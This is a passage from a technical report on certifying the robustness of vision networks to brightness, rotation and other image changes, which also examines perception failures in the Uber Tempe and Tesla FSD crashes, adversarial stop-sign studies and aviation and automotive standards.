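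To model a contrast change, the new layer takes a single input, c, and outputs μ + c(x′ − μ), where μ is a fixed grey level and c ranges between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. The image's values become weights in this layer, so each image needs its own network. The brightness layer works for every image and can also cover noise if the copied pixels may vary a little, but the contrast layer cannot cover noise because c would multiply an unknown pixel value, and verifiers typically support only linear operations.

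The two-pixel network from the explanation of bound propagation, for example, has the margin h₂ − 2h₁, where h₁ depends on the difference between the pixels and h₂ on their sum. At the image (0.6, 0.4), a brightness shift of b leaves the difference at 0.2 and changes the sum to 1.0 + 2b, so the margin is 0.6 + 2b. It stays positive until the image is 0.3 darker, although the largest L-infinity ball with a valid certificate has a radius of 0.15. If contrast is instead scaled by c around μ = 0.5, the margin is 1 − 0.4c, which stays positive until c reaches 2.5.

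A certificate can also cover changes in contrast c and brightness b together, because μ + c(x′ − μ) + b is linear in c and b when the image is fixed. This includes uniform haze, which reduces contrast around one grey level. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a proof for it would need the distance to the surface shown at each pixel, which a single camera doesn't record.

The brightness formula also omits the sensor's limits. Adding 0.5 to a pixel of 0.9 gives 1.4, but a camera would record 1.0. Replacing x′ + b with ReLU(x′ + b) − ReLU(x′ + b − 1) builds this limit into the network and adds two units per pixel, or 2,048 for the Airbus classifier. Without this change, a proof for large shifts includes images no camera would produce and excludes the washed-out images caused by low sun.

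### Rotations and shifts, one interval at a time

Rotation is harder to encode than brightness. Each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point that usually lies between the original pixels, so software averages the four nearest pixels. As the angle grows, the pixel's value follows a curve, which no linear layer can reproduce.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), enclose this curve between two straight lines. Their program, DeepG, splits the range of angles into intervals. For each pixel and interval, it computes the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and fits the line that lies closest beneath those samples. The curve may still dip below this line between samples, so DeepG bounds how fast the pixel's value can change, uses that to calculate a limit on the dip, and lowers the line by that amount. It finds an upper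 line in the same way and passes both to a verifier.

In a worked example, one pixel of a handwritten digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 when the image is rotated by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line beneath these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. The curve between the points might fall 0.08 below this line, so lowering it by that amount and a further tolerance of 0.02 gives the final line, 0.97 − 0.90φ. At 0.1 radians this line gives a lower limit of 0.88, whereas a constant lower limit for the whole interval, which ends at 45 degrees, could be no higher than about 0.30.

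The lines also preserve how all the pixels depend on the same angle. Constant limits lose this connection, which is the dependency problem again. For digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, a method with constant limits certified none of the correctly labelled images, while DeepG certified 77.0%. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the method with constant limits certified 7.1% and DeepG certified 87.8%.

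*Certified geometric robustness* (Noémie Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces DeepG's slow optimisation steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, the new program certifies the same 65% of images as DeepG but takes 1.9 seconds per image instead of 2,390. This speed makes it practical to use narrower rotation intervals, which improve the results more than any other part of the method. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, narrowing the intervals from 6 degrees to 1 degree raises the share certified from 86% to 98%, which is every digit the network labels correctly.

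| Images and permitted change | Correct without the change | Certified, share of all images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 26% | 13% | 1.28 |

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trained the Tiny ImageNet network so that such proofs would succeed, but the network labels only a quarter of unrotated images correctly. All these results are for classifiers, although Noémie Cohen and colleagues want to verify runway detection and say object detection is their next step.

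Rotating an image is a good model of an aircraft rolling around its camera's line of sight, except at the corners, where the formula fills in black and a real camera would show more ground. Scaling is a poorer model of a landing approach because it enlarges the whole image equally, while in a real descent the near end of the runway grows faster than the far end.

### What pixel-norm training contributes

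Balunović and colleagues also compared training methods on digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction. They tried 100 random shifts on each image, recorded how often at least one changed the label, and then ran DeepG.

| Training method | Images broken by a random shift | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training in L-infinity | 45.5% | 20.2% |
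| Certified training in L-infinity | 51.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary, with shifted digits added | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial, with shifted digits added | 1.0% | 77.0% |

This is direct evidence that robustness in a pixel-norm ball does not carry over to shifts. Training for that robustness, whether or not the goal was a certificate, left the network almost as vulnerable to two-pixel shifts as ordinary training did. Adding shifted digits to the training set removed most of the vulnerability.

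With shifted digits already in the training set, adding pixel-norm training raised the share of certified images from 46.5% to 77.0%. It helps because the verifier has to prove the label for every image between the lower and upper lines, including many that no shift produces, and this slack acts like pixel noise on the network's input. Robustness to tiny pixel changes therefore helps prove robustness to geometric changes such as shifts. Narrowing the gap between the lines also helps: in a test with small rotations and scalings, DeepG certified 54.8% of images with an average gap of 0.032 and 96.5% with a gap of 0.010, about 2.5 grey levels.

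### Smoothing over the size of the change

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) apply randomized smoothing to the change itself. Their classifier labels many copies of the image, each changed by a random amount, and takes a vote. They report that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut the accuracy of a strong ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

The method works best when applying a change twice is the same as applying it once at another size. Brightness has this property, since a shift of 0.1 followed by one of 0.2 is a shift of 0.3. The usual smoothing argument then applies to a single number, the size of the shift. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the winning label gets at least 99% of the votes, the label is certified for shifts of up to 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.47. In a 224-by-224 colour image, that is an L2 distance of about 180, compared with 1.16 for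 voting with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5 at the same vote share. As with the Airbus encoding, the argument fails where pixels reach black or white, because a second shift cannot restore what the first one clipped.

Gaussian blur adds up as well, if one measures it by the variance of the blur. Since blur cannot be negative, Li, Rimanic and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution, which they find works better than a normal one. The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the random blur has mean m, and an attacker or a dirty lens first adds a blur of size α. The total blur now always exceeds α, and every stronger blur becomes e^(α/m) times as likely as before. In the worst case, all the votes against the winning label came from strong blurs, so their share grows from 1 − p_A to e^(α/m)(1 − p_A). The label survives while this is below one half, which gives

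$$\alpha < m \,\ln\frac{1}{2(1 - p_A)} .$$

With 99% of the votes, the certificate covers any added blur up to 3.9 times the mean random blur.

Rotating an image twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by the combined angle, because the software interpolates each time. Li, Rimanic and colleagues therefore sample many angles and calculate how far, in pixel distance, any rotated image can be from the nearest sample. If the certified L2 ball around every sample has a radius larger than that distance, the balls cover all the angles in between. They certify 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against rotations of up to 30 degrees. ImageNet is much larger than the image collections the line-fitting methods have handled, but the guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to the voted classifier.

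### Sets learned from example pairs

Some changes have no simple formula, but a camera can record examples of them. In 2020, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learning the set of possible changed images from pairs of images taken before and after a change. A generator network receives the original image and a few extra numbers and learns to produce the changed image. The set contains every image the generator can make from the original while the extra numbers stay inside a small ball.

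Kaulen and colleagues describe a problem set of this kind from the 2025 verification competition. The generator learned to slant handwritten digits, and another network estimates the average slant for each digit. The verifier has to prove that a classifier labels every image correctly when the extra numbers lie in a ball around that average. The combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of the fixed digit, so the eight extra numbers are the only unknowns. Slanting has a known formula, so it doesn't need a learned generator. The method would be more useful for a change without one, such as dusk falling on a street.

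A learned set depends on the examples used to train its generator. An engineer can check the set on image pairs left out of training, by searching for the generated image closest to the real changed one. Some distance δ will nearly always remain. A proof about generated images extends to the real one only if it also holds for every image within δ of the generated set, which is a pixel-norm requirement. Hand-written formulas have the same limitation. A brightness formula, for example, leaves out sensor noise, and Elboher and colleagues allow noise on top of the brightness shift to make their queries more realistic. This makes the proof much harder, because every pixel becomes an unknown again.

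### A camera model in front of the network

For motion, the most physical approach is to model the camera, so that the unknowns are the vehicle's position and angle. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for a landing aircraft. It uses an ideal pinhole camera that produces a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image showing only the two edges of a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long.

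A pinhole camera divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's position through the points where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. Finding which pixels the line between those points crosses then requires only comparing the signs of a few sums, which they do with a network whose weights are set by hand. The network uses 68 ReLU units per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 for both edges in a 256-pixel image. At 224 by 224 pixels, it would need 6.8 million.

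They connect this camera network to a controller that turns the picture into a pitch command, so the combined network maps position to command. They then divide the range of positions into 4,096 cells. For each cell, they use the equations of flight to calculate how far the command can differ from its value at the cell's centre before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. A verifier checks that the command stays within that limit throughout the cell.

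The controller passed, and checking each cell took 76 seconds on average. The published timings cover a random sample of 100 cells and a run of 500. At this rate, all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. The safety requirement was modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch over two seconds of flight, analyzed in 20 steps of a tenth of a second.

This proof still comes closer to establishing safety than a label certificate does, because it covers where the aircraft goes. Its weakness is the image model, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge cannot include noise. They add that real image formation may not fit a piecewise-linear network and that more pixels make the method slower. The competition's taxiway and road proofs use learned generators, which produce richer images, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that such generators have been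 tested only on samples and are not guaranteed to match a real camera. Engineers currently have to choose between an exact model of a very simple scene and a realistic model that has not been proven accurate.

### Why few unknowns make a proof easier

Branch and bound cuts a problem into pieces, and the number of pieces it needs can grow very quickly with the number of unknowns. Noémie Cohen and colleagues cut a 20-degree range of rotation into as many as 1,600 intervals and needed only about a second per image. Cutting the range of each of the Airbus classifier's 1,024 pixels in half would give about 10^308 pieces.

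The advantage shrinks quickly when several changes occur together. Splitting each unknown into 1,000 intervals gives a million pieces for two unknowns and a billion for three. DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly labelled digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees alone. For a mixture of 5% scaling, 5 degrees of rotation and small changes of contrast and brightness, it certified 34.0%, although random testing found no misclassifications among those images.

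Combined changes can also make the network itself fail. *CC-Cert* (2021), which gives probabilistic guarantees, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%. Depending on the measure, the network scored between 47.8% and 58.4% for brightness alone and between 62.4% and 91.6% for contrast alone, but it scored 0.0% on every measure when both changed together. Outdoors, brightness and contrast usually change together, so separate certificates may give a misleading picture of how the network handles a cloud passing over the sun.

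A range of angles or brightness levels is also closer to what a safety engineer has to establish. Engineers can take the roll angles an aircraft reaches on approach from its flight records and state them in a requirement, but they have no such record for deciding whether the pixel-norm radius should be 4 grey levels or 8.

### Which proof implies which

If a pixel-norm ball contains every image that a named change can produce, a certificate for the ball also covers that change. For example, an L-infinity ball of 8/255 contains every image produced by a brightness shift of up to 8 grey levels. With the Airbus value of μ, it also contains those produced by contrast changes of up to about 4%.

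A brightness certificate never implies a norm-ball certificate. The images that differ from x only in brightness form a line through the space of all images, and a proof about that line does not cover the points beside it. In the two-pixel network, darkening is safe up to 0.3, but the image (0.76, 0.24) gets the wrong label at an L-infinity distance of only 0.16. A brightness certificate therefore does not rule out attacks that alter single pixels, which is a reason to keep the norm-ball certificate if the safety claim covers such attacks.

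A useful classifier cannot have certified L-infinity balls large enough to cover rotations. On a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel value is at most 0.5 away from mid-grey, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey picture. A network with certificates of that radius for both a stop sign and a speed limit would have to give the grey picture both labels. But shifting a white lane marking on dark asphalt by one pixel can change the image by more than 0.5, and in Santa Cruz and Shoukry's black-and-white pictures, any movement that alters the image has an L-infinity distance of 1. Such changes can therefore be certified only with a certificate for a named family of image changes.

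A named family of image changes can still contain images whose true label has changed. Elboher and colleagues tested contrast reductions of up to 90%. At that limit, a pedestrian who differs from the road by 0.1 ends up differing by 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, which even a person could hardly see. As with a pixel-norm ball, the engineer has to choose a range within which the label still holds.

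### Changes without a formula

The methods above cover changes that a few numbers can describe, and engineers have no agreed formula of that kind for many of the conditions critics worry about. A shadow with a straight edge needs perhaps three numbers, for its position, angle and darkness. But a tree's shadow is full of holes and a guard rail's is a row of bars, and a proof for one shape does not cover another. Each pixel also jumps from light to dark as the shadow's edge passes over it, so linear bounds on its value are loose unless the parameter intervals are very narrow.

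Describing rain streak by streak takes too many numbers. If each streak needs four, two for its position and one each for length and brightness, then 500 streaks need 2,000, about twice the number of pixels in the Airbus classifier's input. The streaks alone remove the advantage of having few unknowns, and the formula would still have to include drops on the lens and reflections on the wet road. A learned set could describe all this with a few numbers, but training it would take pairs of pictures of the same street, wet and dry, with the traffic in the same places.

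Every certificate in this section proves that the network's answer stays the same, but an unfamiliar object changes the right answer. When an overturned lorry appears on an empty road, for example, the network should stop reporting an empty road. A useful proof would have to guarantee that the network reports an obstacle for every object that might block the road, and nobody can list those objects or write down what they look like.

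## Perception failures and attacks observed on real vehicles

Crash investigations can help determine whether the images a vehicle misread were close, in pixel norm, to images it had read correctly, and whether a certificate could have ruled out the failure. Investigators seldom publish camera frames or network outputs, so the answers often have to be inferred from the conditions they describe.

### The changing labels in the Tempe crash

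On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its final report lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go. Most of the classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

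| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Lidar | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Stationary |
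| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. Whenever an object's label changed, the tracker ignored its earlier positions, so the software could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

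When the software recognised the danger, the car was just over 20 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of more than 8 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. The software also delayed braking for one second, as a precaution against false alarms, and then planned only a gradual slowdown because it could no longer avoid the collision. The operator, who was supposed to step in, had been looking down until about a second before the impact, and her phone was streaming a television show.

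The case gives little support for certificates, although labels that flip several times in a second resemble the sensitivity that certificates are meant to rule out. Every label in the table came from radar or lidar. The software also used cameras, but the NTSB does not report the camera network's output, so nobody can compare the camera images with ones the network handled. Pixel-norm proofs do not apply to lidar scans, which are sets of points in space. Even a camera image would have changed by far more than any certified radius, because the car moved about 22 metres while the label was alternating between vehicle and unknown object.

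A constant label would not necessarily have saved her either. The software twice kept a label long enough to use her earlier positions, at 3.9 seconds as a vehicle and at 2.5 seconds as a bicycle, and both times it predicted that she would continue along the next lane. A longer unbroken history might have revealed her sideways movement, but the published data are not enough to tell. The correct label would have been more useful, because the software could predict a mid-block crossing if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

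The two NTSB documents give different reasons for the missing label. The earlier one, *Vehicle Automation Report*, states that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. The final report states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing there. If the earlier explanation is right, a design rule caused the error, and no proof about a network would have removed it.

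Uber changed the tracker to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and removed the one-second delay. It then replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the result does not isolate the effect of the tracker because the new version included other changes. But the tracker repair works whatever causes the labels to change, whereas a certificate would address only changes caused by small differences between images.

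### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began examining crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the first stage of its investigation in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

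NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

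The regulator then opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents. In July 2026 it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which set a deadline of 12 August for more evidence, including video of the crashes and the distances at which FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and glare. The investigation was apparently still open in October, and public reports from that month mention no resulting recall.

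Without the crash video, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can measure how far the images were from ones that FSD handled, but a simple calculation gives a fair idea. Suppose glare washes out a tenth of a 224-by-224 colour image, raising the values there by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. That changes the image by about 61 in L2 and 127 grey levels in L-infinity, so a certificate for the same road without glare would not cover it.

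Certificates are more relevant to the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle, because the image may have changed gradually. Suppose a car follows a lorry at a constant distance into thickening haze, and the lorry loses half its contrast in two seconds. At 30 frames per second, each pixel value in the lorry's image changes by at most about one grey level per frame, well inside the usual L-infinity ball. A certificate for one frame would guarantee that the network still detects the lorry in the next.

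Certificates would not necessarily have kept the lorry in view. Over the 60 frames the changes add up to as much as 64 grey levels. If the network eventually loses the lorry, the proof must fail for the last frame in which it is detected. Certified training could help only by letting the network detect the lorry in thicker haze. Earlier experiments give little reason to expect this, since networks trained for pixel-norm robustness did worse in fog than ordinary ones.

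A certificate could not replace the missing warning either, because the certified radius measures how stable the network's answer is, not how much the camera can see. A network shown an almost uniformly white image may report an empty road and give the same answer throughout a large ball around that image.

Another sensor, such as radar, might have helped more. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for the material behind it. The title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

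### Cases with too little evidence

Other recent cases are harder to use as evidence about perception. In October 2026, NHTSA agreed to evaluate a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites four incidents, none of them a crash. A taxi might exceed the limit because a network misread the sign, because the software treated the school zone as inactive, or because the planner set a speed above a correctly read limit. Only the first cause would concern perception, and NHTSA has made no finding.

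A few days later, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The scene contained cones, flares and flashing lights, an unusual arrangement that a network might fail to recognise. But it will not be clear whether FSD was driving until investigators publish the car's data.

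Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal filings that list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged in three more fatal US crashes. They question how much the public can learn from these filings, since parts of them are redacted. Knowing that the system was engaged does not establish that its perception failed, or how many grey levels separated the decisive image from a familiar one.

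There seems to be no record of aircraft incidents involving learned vision networks, since no function of a certified civil aircraft is publicly known to depend on one. The Airbus taxiing classifier and runway detector are research networks, and the 400 flights filmed for the classifier are not a record of a network guiding aircraft in service.

The lack of accidents is therefore no evidence that these networks are reliable. Even if a learned landing aid completed 400 independent flights without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one flight in 130.

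### The stop sign and the bag

None of these investigations concerns a deliberate attack. The best-known attack scenario is a stop sign altered so that people still read it correctly but a car's network does not. Critics such as Gilmer and colleagues reply that anyone who wants a car to miss the sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag.

The strongest answer to the critics is that a sign with a few odd stickers could stay in place for weeks, whereas somebody will probably report a missing sign because it affects every driver. The stickers affect only cars that use a vulnerable network, and to everyone else they look like ordinary vandalism. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety can delay detection in this way.

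A hidden sign and a missing one have the same effect on the car, so a defence that handles one can handle the other. Uber's test cars, for example, drove only on routes that the company had mapped in advance, and the maps included traffic signs. Such a car can stop at a junction where the map shows a stop sign even if its cameras find none, although the map may be out of date. A certificate for the sign network would not help with a missing sign.

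A pixel-norm certificate would not cover most stickers either. A black sticker on a white letter changes pixel values by more than half of the scale from black to white, while the usual L-infinity budget is about 3% of that scale. The L2 distance depends on how large the sign appears. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view might capture a sign 75 centimetres wide from 15 metres away, in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. Stickers that cover a quarter of the sign and change each value there by 0.5 would change the frame by about 33 in L2. If software shrinks the frame to 224 pixels wide, the distance is about 3.8, which is still more than the largest radius in common use.

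At 30 metres, the L2 distance in the small frame falls to about 1.9, so a ball of radius 3 would contain the altered sign. But the sign is then only about five pixels wide, and a ball of radius 4 would also contain the same scene with no sign. An L2 certificate large enough to cover stickers on a distant sign therefore comes close to requiring that the network give the same output with or without the sign. A useful proof against stickers would instead cover every possible change within a region of limited size, with the rest of the image fixed.

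### Whether altered signs change what a car does

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested in simulation whether altered stop signs would make a car run them, whereas most studies of sign attacks count the frames in which a detector misses the sign. They printed full-size versions of altered signs from earlier research, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four common detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car, with a tracker, planner and controller similar to those in real systems, towards a stop sign and randomly discarded detections at the miss rates measured on the road.

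No altered sign made the car cross the stop line in any run. The tests covered speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed for each combination of detector and sign. Yet when Wang and colleagues measured the attacks by single frames, the success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. The table shows how often two of the detectors found a normal sign and an altered one.

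| Distance to the sign | YOLO v2, normal sign | YOLO v2, altered sign | YOLO v3, normal sign | YOLO v3, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |

At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. YOLO v3 missed the altered sign in most frames beyond 20 metres, but detected it 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker registered the sign before the car had to brake, so the car stopped. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern throughout, because the attacks were weakest at the distances where the car had to detect the sign to stop in time.

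The highest success rate, 71.2% for YOLO v2, also overstates the effect of altering the sign. It equals the average share of missed frames over all nine distance ranges, and this detector missed even the unaltered sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the alteration accounts for only about five percentage points. Researchers who report success by frame should also give the figure for an unaltered sign.

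Some features of the experiment favour the tracker. The simulation seems to have discarded each detection independently of the ones before it, whereas real misses tend to come in runs. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames per second, a car covers five metres in about 11 frames. If a detector finds the sign in 38.2% of frames and its misses are independent, it misses the sign in all 11 only about once in 200 approaches. The simulations also used a single map at noon on a sunny day.

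The tracker's protection has limits even in the simulation. When Wang and colleagues designed attacks with the whole vehicle in mind, the violation rate rose by about 70%, which must mean percentage points because the original attacks had caused no violations. The 2023 results support the critics' argument that errors that look serious in single frames may have no effect on the car, but they also show that a determined attacker can cause errors that do. A pixel-norm certificate would not have protected against the stronger attacks, because Wang and colleagues allow the attacker to change pixels on the sign by any amount.

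### Tests on commercial cars

Research detectors may differ from those that carmakers sell. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reports that altered signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions. This result shows that the danger extends beyond the laboratory, but a single system does not show how common the weakness is.

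*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems, but most did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. According to the paper, one probable reason is "spatial memorization", which many of today's commercial systems use. These systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so a later miss does not erase it.

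This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose an alteration hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, the car has 20 frames in which to detect it, and one detection is enough. If the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden in only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of approaches. But a fake sign that is detected in only 10% of frames will be detected at least once in about 88% of approaches, and the system may then remember a sign that does not exist. Requiring several detections would make fake signs less likely to be accepted but real signs easier to hide.

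Memory and tracking can compensate for errors or prolong them, depending on the design. In the stop-sign simulations, the tracker kept following the sign through frames in which the detector missed it. In Tempe, the tracker discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her label changed, which made a series of wrong labels more harmful. Certified accuracy scores each image separately, so it cannot distinguish these designs.

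### What crash files leave out

Crash investigators see only the errors that the rest of the vehicle and the driver failed to correct. If a detector loses a cyclist for one frame and finds her in the next, the error usually won't appear in a crash file. NHTSA counts an incident as a crash only if there is a physical impact. It also limits its Tesla investigation to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent it from classifying objects or the road properly. This restricts the investigation to badly degraded images, so it is unlikely to find a crash caused by a change of a few grey levels.

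Crashes provide little information about perception, as Uber's records illustrate. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. A test car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one, it hit a bent bollard that partly blocked its lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. These counts don't measure how often the software misread something and recovered.

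An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 brief misreadings for every long spell of blindness in glare. The tracker corrects all but one in ten million misreadings, drivers correct for all but one in 100 spells of blindness, and every uncorrected error causes a crash. For each spell of blindness, the fleet then has 0.001 crashes from misreadings and 0.01 from glare, so glare causes ten of every 11 crashes but only about one in 10,000 errors.

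Whether this selection matters depends on the question. Crashes are the right cases to study for preventing crashes with today's vehicles, and the known ones involved glare, fog, dust and tracking design. Measuring how often networks react to tiny changes requires logs from ordinary driving, because the crash files would look much the same whether such reactions were rare or constant. That frequency also matters for future vehicles, because a driverless car lacks the human who now corrects some errors, and a system that steers directly from camera images may have no separate tracker to compensate for a missed frame.

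Crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla told the regulator that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven in fog or glare, but the regulator has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, not for mileage in those conditions specifically. Without that figure, it is unclear whether nine crashes represent a high or low rate.

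## What aviation and automotive standards accept robustness proofs for

A manufacturer needs approval before its vehicle has an accident record, so regulators and standards committees decide in advance what evidence about a neural network counts. None of the main aviation and automotive regulations and standards is known to require a pixel-norm certificate or specify a perturbation radius, but some allow a certificate as evidence.

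The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed text. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) lists numbered objectives for applicants and, for most of them, the evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA is also writing binding rules. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, are jointly drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to apply formal methods (mathematical proof techniques, including verifiers) to any neural network. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets general requirements for robustness.

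| Text | Standing in October 2026 | Pixel-norm proofs | Who sets the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, with a newer version out since June 2026 | Allowed, with reservations | The applicant, from the expected disturbances |
| EASA rule proposal | Awaiting EASA's replies to comments | EASA's announcement names no method | Not settled |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | The committee's 2025 overview does not mention them | Not settled |
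| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Neither required nor excluded | The manufacturer |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | Allowed, with a method for doing them | The developer, from a description of the domain |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but reaches cars and aircraft through their own rules | Not required | The Act gives no size |

### What "stability" and "robustness" mean

EASA splits what researchers call robustness into two properties. A model is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. In EASA's notation,

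$$\|x'-x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\| < \varepsilon, \qquad x, x' \in X,$$

where X is the set of possible inputs. Here δ is the radius of the ball and ε limits the change in the output. EASA gives no value for either and does not choose a norm.

When a model f returns scores, EASA's condition limits how far each score can move, while a label certificate guarantees only that the top-scoring label stays the same. Suppose label A scores 0.70 and label B scores 0.20. If every score must move by less than ε = 0.2, the margin of 0.50 shrinks by less than 0.4 and the label stays A. With ε = 0.3, the margin could vanish, so EASA's condition guarantees the label only if ε is at most half the margin. A label certificate would allow A to fall to 0.36 while B rises to 0.35. Software that discards detections scoring below 0.5 would then lose the object, even though its label never changed.

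EASA's formula is also a global requirement, since it applies to every pair of inputs in X. If f returns labels, no useful classifier can satisfy it, because some nearly identical images fall on opposite sides of a label boundary. An applicant has to apply the formula to scores or positions, or check it image by image.

EASA uses "robustness" more broadly, to mean the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". Its examples of adverse conditions include snow, fog, inputs unlike the training data and adversarial inputs. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics company, described robustness in a presentation as the response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which engineers designed the network. Under these definitions, a proof for a small pixel-norm ball around an ordinary image is mainly evidence of stability, and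 it does not cover adverse conditions such as fog.

ISO/IEC (2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed", and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. Both terms are useful because a network should ignore noise but react when a pedestrian appears. A note to the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to react to informative changes, which contradicts the definition and is presumably a slip.

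### Where a proof may count

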